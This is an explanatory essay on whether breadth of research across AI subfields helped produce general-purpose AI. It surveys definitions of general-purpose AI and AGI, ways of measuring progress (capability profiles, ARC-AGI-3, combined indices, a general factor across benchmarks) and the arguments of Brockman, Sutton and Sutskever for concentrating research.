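# Whether research breadth across AI subfields contributes to general-purpose AI

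## Subfields, research breadth and what general-purpose AI means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that normally take human intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. Its researchers work in subfields, such as computer vision, natural language processing and reinforcement learning, which have their own problems, datasets and conferences. In recent years companies have built single systems that handle problems from many subfields, and researchers disagree about how much the breadth of earlier research contributed to them. Some think working on many problems in parallel is how the field arrives at general-purpose AI, while others think it scatters people, money and computing that one line of work could use better.

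### Three subfields with separate histories

Computer vision researchers try to extract information from images and video. A standard task is image classification, which means choosing the name of the object in a photograph from a fixed list. Natural language processing deals with text. A typical problem is translating a sentence from French into English.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make decisions. The program takes actions in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome. Training makes the rewarded kinds of action more frequent. The best-known task is the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, and the only reward signal in its training was winning or losing, according to AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part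 of Stanford University's 2021 review of the field.

The field split along these lines partly because, according to *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019), nobody had a definition of intelligence precise enough to work toward. Researchers instead took human abilities one at a time and built a field around each, such as computer vision for seeing and language processing for talking. This account fits reinforcement learning less well, because that subfield grew out of studies of trial-and-error learning and out of optimal control, the branch of engineering that works out how best to steer a system over time. *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher* (2018) recounts that "AI" long meant programs that reason with symbols and logic, and that machine learning, in which programs learn from data, counted as AI only "if push came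 to shove".

The subfields also needed different skills. Before about 2010, learning programs got little out of raw pixels or sentences, so specialists first wrote code to convert them into more informative measurements, which is called feature engineering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of SIFT, a 1999 vision method that finds distinctive points in a picture and describes each one in a way that still works when the picture is resized or rotated. This method doesn't help with sentences. Moving from vision to language was also hard, because reading a language paper used to require training in computational linguistics, as Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) point out in *Should attention be all we need?*

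Shared datasets deepened the divisions between subfields. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers interested in learning held their first workshop in 1981, and some years later a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. Ranking methods by their scores on a common dataset became normal practice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA, the US military's research agency, with the money and authority to impose this practice. A common test like this, called a benchmark, gives a community one target, so a group competing on a photograph benchmark has little reason to consider a text one. The venues listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) include the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing and, for learning methods in general,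 the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Common tools, separate communities

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, removed much of the technical reason for the separation between subfields. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. When the network gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Given enough examples, the network learns to extract useful measurements from raw input, so people don't have to design them by hand.

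The accepted turning point is December 2012, when Krizhevsky and colleagues presented AlexNet, a network that sharply cut the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the new era from then. The same kind of software could now serve many subfields. For instance, reinforcement learning researchers could train a network to go straight from a camera image to an action, as *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) describes. Vision and language researchers still favoured different network designs for some years, until the transformer, which came from translation research, spread across both fields. Fishman and Hancox-Li call these two steps waves of unification.

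The research communities stayed separate even as their tools merged. Deep learning got its own conference in 2013, but the vision and language conferences continued. Reinforcement learning researchers later founded their own conference, which first met in August 2024, according to Sony AI's *RLC 2024*. Scott Niekum, one of its organisers, told UMass Amherst that they wanted a smaller and more focused conversation than AI events with over 15,000 attendees allow. In May 2026, *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* still described vision and language as "independent fields", though with growing interest in problems that need both. A subfield today is therefore mostly a set of problems and the people who work on them, and much less a separate set of tools than it was in 2005.

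### General-purpose AI and AGI

A general-purpose AI system can competently perform a wide range of tasks without being rebuilt for each one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks".

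Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 volume, general-purpose AI must be usable for a wide range of tasks, but it can work with a narrow range of data types. A model that handles only text can qualify. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, can also qualify because biologists can adapt such models to many different problems in their field.

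Counting a system's tasks is difficult because the count depends on how its use is described. The same system can look general if its use is described as "social media" and narrow if it is described as predicting the next piece of text. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) raises this problem and settles, with some reservations, on counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, which is probably the most workable reading. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the issue. Most of the definitions surveyed in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describe what a model produces, and few capture generality at all.

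Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Unlike general-purpose AI, AGI has to perform at least as well as people. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) splits general intelligence into generality, which is how an agent's successes are distributed over different tasks, and capability, which is how difficult a task it can manage on average. A chess program has great capability but almost no generality. A mediocre chatbot that drafts letters, translates menus and explains tax forms is general but not very capable, and it is already general-purpose AI. AGI would need both generality and capability, at or above human level on nearly all tasks.

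It is also easier to agree on which systems are general-purpose AI than on which are AGI. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that several existing models met its criteria for general-purpose AI, while it treated AGI as a potential future system. More evidence of a model's abilities does not necessarily settle whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that when researchers announced "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disputed whether that made it AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human-centred definitions altogether, because human abilities are only a small part of what intelligence could be. Researchers also dispute whether AGI is a useful goal. General-purpose AI is the easier outcome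 to study because such systems already exist and the history of their ingredients can be traced.

### How developers make and release a general-purpose model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data by predicting parts of it, such as the next word in a text. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model with broad background knowledge, which developers refine in later stages.

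Reinforcement learning is both a subfield and one of those later stages. The model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards good attempts, so the model learns by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), judged that a version that rewards answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming, became a major stage in training language models in 2025.

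An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can run the model and train it further, but without the data and code they cannot reproduce the developer's training process. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe.

### Three things called breadth

Arguments about whether breadth helps often go wrong because the word can mean three things. The first is how the whole field divides its researchers, funds and computers among subfields and approaches. The second is how a single laboratory divides its own. These are both forms of research breadth. The third, training breadth, is the variety of data types and tasks on which developers train a single model.

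Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. A company that only trains text models has almost no research breadth of its own, but it may take its network design from translation research, its training algorithms from optimisation specialists and a few techniques from vision papers, all freely available. If it overtakes a rival with twenty research programmes, that is some evidence for running a focused laboratory, but not that the field could have done without the vision papers.

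Today's large models rest on decades of work in machine learning, optimisation, language, vision and other fields, in universities as well as companies. But a handful of companies have built nearly all large models, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* observed in 2021.

AlphaGo shows a different mismatch. DeepMind built it by combining several AI methods, including deep learning from human examples, reinforcement learning and a search procedure that explores possible lines of play. According to AI100, the methodology was general, "but the Go player was not". The trained program could only play Go, so it had no training breadth and was not general-purpose AI, even though it drew on several lines of research. A lack of benefit from training breadth also doesn't show that research breadth contributed nothing. If adding pictures to a model's training data made it no better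 at text, vision research might still have given that model half its design, because ideas from one subfield can help another even when its data does not.

### Four claims

The case for and against breadth comes down to four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Ideas travel between subfields. A method that someone invents for one problem turns out to work on another, so a field with many problems produces more methods for everyone. This depends on people noticing each other's work. Draux, in *Fragmentation of AI research*, doubts that they do so reliably, because researchers in different disciplines rarely organise conferences together and most journals keep to one field. She offers this as an observation and does not measure it.

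2. Skills transfer inside a model. Transfer is a gain on one task or data type that comes from training on another. Its opposite is interference, a loss on one task that comes from training on another; in the severe form that AI100 describes, a network learning new tasks forgets how to do the old ones. Here the claim is about training breadth, and it could be false even if ideas travel freely.

3. Variety insures against a wrong bet. If the leading approach reaches a limit, a field that kept others alive has somewhere to turn. Fishman and Hancox-Li worry about path dependence, where a method stays ahead because the tools and habits have grown up around it. Their examples include spiking neural networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change. Researchers proposed these in the 1990s as an alternative to standard networks, and they never caught on, in large part because they run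 awkwardly on standard hardware. Whether they would have been any good with equal investment is unknown.

4. Spreading effort slows the most promising line. A researcher or a chip at work on one approach is not at work on another, and a large training run may be out of reach for a laboratory that divides its computing twenty ways. The claim is strongest when people can tell in advance which line is most promising, and when that line can actually absorb more people and machines.

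All four can be true together. Borrowed ideas, transfer and insurance might each be real benefits and still take more resources than they are worth, so the size of each benefit matters most.

### Counterfactual contribution

The size of a contribution is difficult to measure. The counterfactual contribution of a piece of work is the progress that would not have happened, or would have come later, without it. Suppose a vision group publishes a technique in 2015 and every language model has it by 2018. If a language group would have found the same technique in 2016, the vision group brought it forward by one year. If nobody else would have found it for decades, the contribution is much larger. The citations would look the same in both cases, so showing that people used the work is not enough.

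It is hard to know how much ImageNet, a dataset of photographs, sped up the development of today's language models, because nobody can observe how deep learning would have progressed without it. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark everybody understood to change minds. He thinks that without such benchmarks, acceptance might have come many years later, or perhaps not even by the time he was speaking. If he is right, ImageNet sped up the arrival of today's language models, which are also deep networks, and abandoning vision research would have set the field back considerably. But larger datasets and faster chips were also driving the field toward deep learning, and they might have led to a convincing demonstration elsewhere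 within a year or two.

The same problem is worse for the claim that spreading effort slows progress, because that claim concerns work that never took place. A historian can trace where the transformer came from, but not what a thousand vision researchers would have discovered had they all worked on language instead. Histories of successful techniques also tend to favor breadth, since they start from ideas that worked and leave out the many that failed.

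Training breadth is the exception because researchers can test its effect against a real counterfactual. They can train two models with the same design and the same amount of computing, give only one of them images, and compare the results. They can't do this for a whole laboratory, let alone a whole field, because they have no second copy to run.

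## How progress toward general-purpose AI is measured

A measure of progress toward general-purpose AI has to account for both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. Some researchers report the two separately, and others average them into one number. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, prefers to measure how efficiently a system learns. The choice of measure affects any argument about breadth, because some scores rise when a system improves at what it already does best, while others barely change until its weakest ability improves.

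### Levels of performance and generality

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which presents a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* defines generality in this grid as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds for the levels, which run from 0 (no AI) to 5. A "Competent" general system, at level 2, matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" requires outperforming everyone. AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso system. The general systems of about 2024 only reached level 1, "Emerging AGI".

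The grid keeps a brilliant Go program from looking like a step toward generality. However, it measures breadth coarsely, classing each system as either narrow or general, so a chatbot that learns to interpret X-rays and transcribe speech may not change position. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this two-way split and propose five grades of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are.

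Placing a system on the grid also requires skilled adults' scores on most cognitive tasks, and few such scores exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the 2023 grid, acknowledges that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a new list of human cognitive abilities as a first step toward better tests.

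### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. The framework has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that scores 100 would be AGI.

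| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds or images | 2 | 4 |
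| Long-term memory storage | Remembering last week's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition, rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 did not improve at storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers get around this weakness by letting a model reread enormous amounts of text in each session. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are.

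The framework is a list of tasks with sample questions, and people grade a system on them by hand. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but two careful graders could reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a system meets the framework's standard for breadth by covering the ten domains, and does not have to show that its abilities carry over to new conditions.

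### Why the choice of average matters

With equal weights, a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points for speed. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

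The arithmetic mean can hide a weakness because high scores elsewhere make up for it. Suppose one model scores 90 in language, 90 in mathematics and 10 in vision, and another scores 63, 63 and 64. Both average 63.3. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is about 43 for the first model and about 63 for the second.

The choice of mean also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Raising the first model's vision score from 10 to 20 adds 3.3 points to its arithmetic mean, and so does raising its language score from 90 to 100, so a laboratory that judged itself by that mean would have no reason to prefer vision. With the geometric mean, the vision improvement adds about 11 points and the language improvement less than 2.

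Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these averages as members of one family. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the general formula is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The generalized mean is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p approaches minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 scores 58% by the arithmetic mean, 16% by the geometric mean and 24% by this combined measure.

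The 16% shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends heavily on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were 1%, GPT-5 would score about 39%. An unusable ability can still hold back the others, but how much depends on the job. For example, a lack of hearing would prevent someone from interpreting speech but not from translating printed contracts.

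### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

All of these scores measure what a system can do after training. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises Chollet's 2019 argument that this measures skill, not intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, evaluators can give a system unfamiliar tasks and measure how much experience it needs to learn them, without having to list every task that matters.

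The first two versions of his test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few "before" and "after" pairs, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces these puzzles with 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out how each game behaves and guess its goal. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the earlier versions measured passive reasoning, while the new one tests whether an agent can adapt on the fly.

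Models initially scored very poorly on ARC-AGI-3. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for that model from later in the year, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore measures the model and its harness together, and changing the harness can shift the score by more than a third of the scale.

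The test also compares how many actions people and models need. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, recruited about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

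It is harder to settle whether this makes Astra an efficient learner in Chollet's sense, because the count starts when the game starts and leaves out the vast amount of material the model learned from in training. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks.

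### Combined indices

Two organisations publish indices that merge many benchmarks into one number, and they build them differently.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index as a weighted arithmetic mean of nine evaluations. These fall into four categories, each weighted 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The largest components count for 15% each, and one of them has models work through multi-week business projects with thousands of source files. Most of the material is English text, although models that accept images receive some. Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately, outside the index, so a model could become much better at understanding speech without raising its index score.

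Because the total is the mean of the category scores, it can hide differences between them. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category.

Artificial Analysis also replaces its evaluations when models master them, so its scores don't form a continuous series. When it introduced version 4.0, top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported, though no model had become worse. In November 2026 the company gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, a score of 65, which can't be compared with the old 73.

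The research group Epoch AI designed its index around this problem, since benchmarks tend to stop being informative within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

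Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three at once from the available results. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

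Because the formula links easy benchmarks to hard ones, a 2023 model and a 2026 model can appear on one scale even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values determine the scale for all other models. The drawback is that the formula assumes each model has a single capability. A model that is better at mathematics can have the same index as one that is better at operating a computer, and the formula treats their different strengths as noise.

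### One general factor, and what might cause it

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is necessary for a single number to be a fair summary of their performance. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

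Psychologists have known this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest. Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Researchers estimate such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

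For language models the share is often higher, though it depends on which models and benchmarks go in:

- Ilić and Gignac, whose work Krakauer reviews, found about 66% with 591 models and 12 benchmarks.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to two further factors that stand out from chance.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only about half, in a collection that includes video and computer-use tests as well as exams.
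- Krakauer found 90%, but with 19 models and five benchmarks, all of them tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or code.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single general factor in the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Another study found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, whereas Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict partly to test collections that cover too little of what models can do. Krakauer also reports that the general factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. The later group contains four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change.

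Several more mundane explanations would produce the same correlations as transfer, so a strong general factor does not by itself show that practice at mathematics, for example, makes models better at everything else.

Model size is probably the most important reason that scores on different tests correlate. If large models beat small ones on every test, the scores will correlate whether or not the skills within a model affect one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. In a statistical model that accounts for size separately, that factor disappeared and the fit improved.

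A sample of models that spans several years will also show high correlations between scores on different tasks, because early models do worse than recent ones at almost everything. Models may also share strengths because, as Krakauer notes, they learn from largely the same internet text.

Epoch AI's article on "Claudiness" describes two ways AI models could improve across many tasks, a distinction that bears directly on research breadth. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The article reports a hint of the contingent world in a second, weaker factor, though by its own account this factor is only borderline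 significant. The factor mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models did well at acting as agents and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's priorities at the time.

A high general factor can coexist with strange gaps. Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as images and 0.99 when it also received a text description that added no new information. People who could see their earlier moves scored about 0.98.

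The correlations are some evidence against interference between skills. Developers regularly release models that improve on nearly everything, which would be difficult if improving one skill usually damaged another. But developers may be preventing the damage by using more computing power and data, so this doesn't show that the skills help each other.

### Where capability stood in December 2026

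By December 2026 AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* reports that the proof came with a version written for the proof checker Lean. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

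Scores have risen similarly on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% when they introduced it in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. The tools don't seem to account for most of the increase, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions that Artificial Analysis runs without tools. The exam covers many subjects but tests only one kind of work, answering questions with known answers.

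A system can become much more capable without its measured generality increasing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 all ten points for mathematics in 2025, because their scale stops at the level of a highly proficient educated adult. Their framework measures how much of the human range a system covers. Mathematical breakthroughs such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are far outside that range, so they would not change the score.

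The state of robotics is much harder to judge from these measures. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. One of their sample questions is about the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, but the test does not require a system to close one. The general column of the *Levels of AGI* grid covers non-physical tasks, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), and the Artificial Analysis index does not test robots either. The rapid gains of 2026 are therefore gains in work that a computer can do without a robot, and they do not show how well a general-purpose robot would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

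### From scores to causes

Between releases, a developer may change the network design, the training data, the amount of computing, the later stages of training and the software around the model. A benchmark score reflects the combined effect of these changes. Epoch AI's index, for instance, uses only benchmark results, so it can show that a model improved but not how. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also uses its scale to estimate how fast algorithms in general have improved, but this estimate still combines the effects of ideas from vision research and language research.

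The profile does not show which research produced a gain. The ten points that GPT-5 gained for seeing and hearing may have come from decades of research in vision and speech, but the score would be the same if OpenAI had taken a design from language research and fed it images and sound. Similarly, the seven points for reasoning might be partly due to a training technique that began in vision research.

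Scores also affect what people work on. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that the major benchmarks push the field toward building the next top-ranked model, because they all rank single models and a high rank brings investment and staff. If so, part of the agreement between benchmarks may reflect what developers choose to pursue.

Comparing models with each other also fails to measure the value of techniques they all share, and this affects old ideas most. If every leading model of 2026 uses a technique that vision researchers published ten years earlier, that technique explains none of the differences in their rankings, even if it is essential to all of them.

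## The arguments for spreading research and for concentrating it

Benchmark scores can't be used to tell which research produced a gain, so people who allocate money and chips argue from experience, history and economics. Several of the best-known arguments come from the heads of AI companies. They know more than outsiders about what their models can do, but each has a stake in the approach he recommends, so the reasons they give should count for more than how confident they are.

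### Brockman's case for a single line of models

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for concentration in an April 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). OpenAI had just closed its video generator, Sora, to focus mainly on its GPT models. Researchers had long debated how far text models could go, but Brockman considered the question settled. He said that the technology "is going to go to AGI" and that OpenAI could see a "line of sight" to it.

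Brockman's main reason for dropping Sora was a shortage of computing power. OpenAI had ranked its possible products, with a personal assistant and a system that solves hard problems at the top, and it expected to have too little computing power even for those two. Sora was also built very differently from the GPT models, on what Brockman called "a different branch of the tech tree", and he thought one company would struggle to sustain both.

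OpenAI was reducing its research breadth while keeping its training breadth. It kept image generation and speech because it could build both on the GPT architecture, and it continued the Sora research for use in robotics. Someone who believes that general-purpose AI needs pictures and sound could therefore agree with Brockman, provided that one architecture can handle both.

As evidence for his forecast, Brockman described a physicist who gave a model a problem he had worked on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 are much stronger evidence of the same kind. They show that this line of models goes further than many people expected, but not that other lines would have failed with the same resources. Brockman doesn't claim that they would have. He said almost any mathematically sound idea in deep learning starts to give good results, and the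 field's problem is "too much opportunity". When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by doubling down on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes".

His argument is therefore fairly strong for one company with too few chips, but much weaker for a whole field, where other companies and universities can pursue the branches of research that OpenAI drops.

### Adding up vectors

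Brockman also used an analogy with vectors, which are quantities with a length and a direction, such as a step of one metre to the north-east. "The sum of random vectors is zero," he said, whereas people who align their vectors can move in a direction.

Imagine 100 researchers who each push a project one step. If they all push the same way, it moves 100 steps. If each picks a direction at random, the average result over many repetitions is indeed zero, because no direction is favoured. In any single repetition, though, the project will almost certainly end up some distance from where it began. The squared length of the total is

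|v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀|² = Σ |vᵢ|² + Σ vᵢ·vⱼ (over all i ≠ j)

Every step has length 1, so the first sum is 100. Each product in the second sum is positive when two steps point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones, so these products average to zero. The expected squared distance is 100, and a typical distance is its square root, 10. For *n* steps, random pushing covers a distance of about √n, while aligned pushing covers *n*.

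This tenfold advantage is large, but it assumes that researchers choose their directions at random, which they don't. Suppose instead that each of the 100 is off course by 60 degrees, some to the left and some to the right. Each still moves half a step toward the goal, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so together they advance 50 steps. Loose coordination would then lose half of the progress, while complete randomness loses nine tenths.

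The larger problem is that a failed robotics project doesn't cancel a successful translation project the way a step south cancels a step north. The failed project uses up money and time, though researchers may learn something from it about what doesn't work. If a field tries 100 approaches and one succeeds, everybody can adopt that one, so the outcome depends more on the best result than on the sum of all the results.

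Brockman's picture also assumes the right direction is known. If aligned researchers pick the wrong one, they go 100 steps the wrong way. The picture suits a team that has already chosen a model and has to build it, because engineers with incompatible designs can undo each other's work, but it is little help in choosing the model.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument for concentration is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem.

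He gives four examples. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a DARPA speech recognition competition in the 1970s, methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as SIFT.

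Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, but a researcher on a two-year project has a roughly fixed amount of it, so the easiest way to get a better result is to build in some expert knowledge. This works at first, but the gains later level off, and the built-in knowledge makes the program harder to scale up. In principle a researcher could both build in knowledge and develop methods that make use of more computing, but Sutton points out that time spent on one is taken from the other.

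If he is right, much of the specialised work in the subfields had little lasting value. Rules about the vocal tract were no use for translation, and they turned out not to help much with speech either. This is a serious objection to the idea that every subfield contributes to general-purpose AI.

"The Bitter Lesson" is less of an objection to trying many general methods. Sutton names search and learning as the two that scale, but he doesn't say which kind of learning to prefer or recommend learning from text. He wants agents that "can discover like we can" and warns against building in what people have already discovered. A language model learns from the written record of human discoveries, so one could cite that passage for or against language models.

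Sutton's own history also supports variety, since he writes that breakthroughs arrive through "an opposing approach". In chess, the breakthrough depended on people building large search programs while most specialists disliked the idea. If the field had settled on a single approach in advance, it would probably have chosen the one that lost. The four cases support concentrating on a scalable method once people can recognise it, but before that they support continuing work on rival approaches. Sutton also picked these cases with hindsight, and even in them human design did not disappear entirely. He acknowledges that the winning vision networks keep some built-in structure, notably convolution, which applies the same small detector across the whole picture.

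### Sutskever on companies and ideas

Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They could predict that more data and computing would improve their models, while paying people to look for new ideas might produce nothing. In his view, everyone therefore pursued scaling, and the world ended up with "more companies than ideas".

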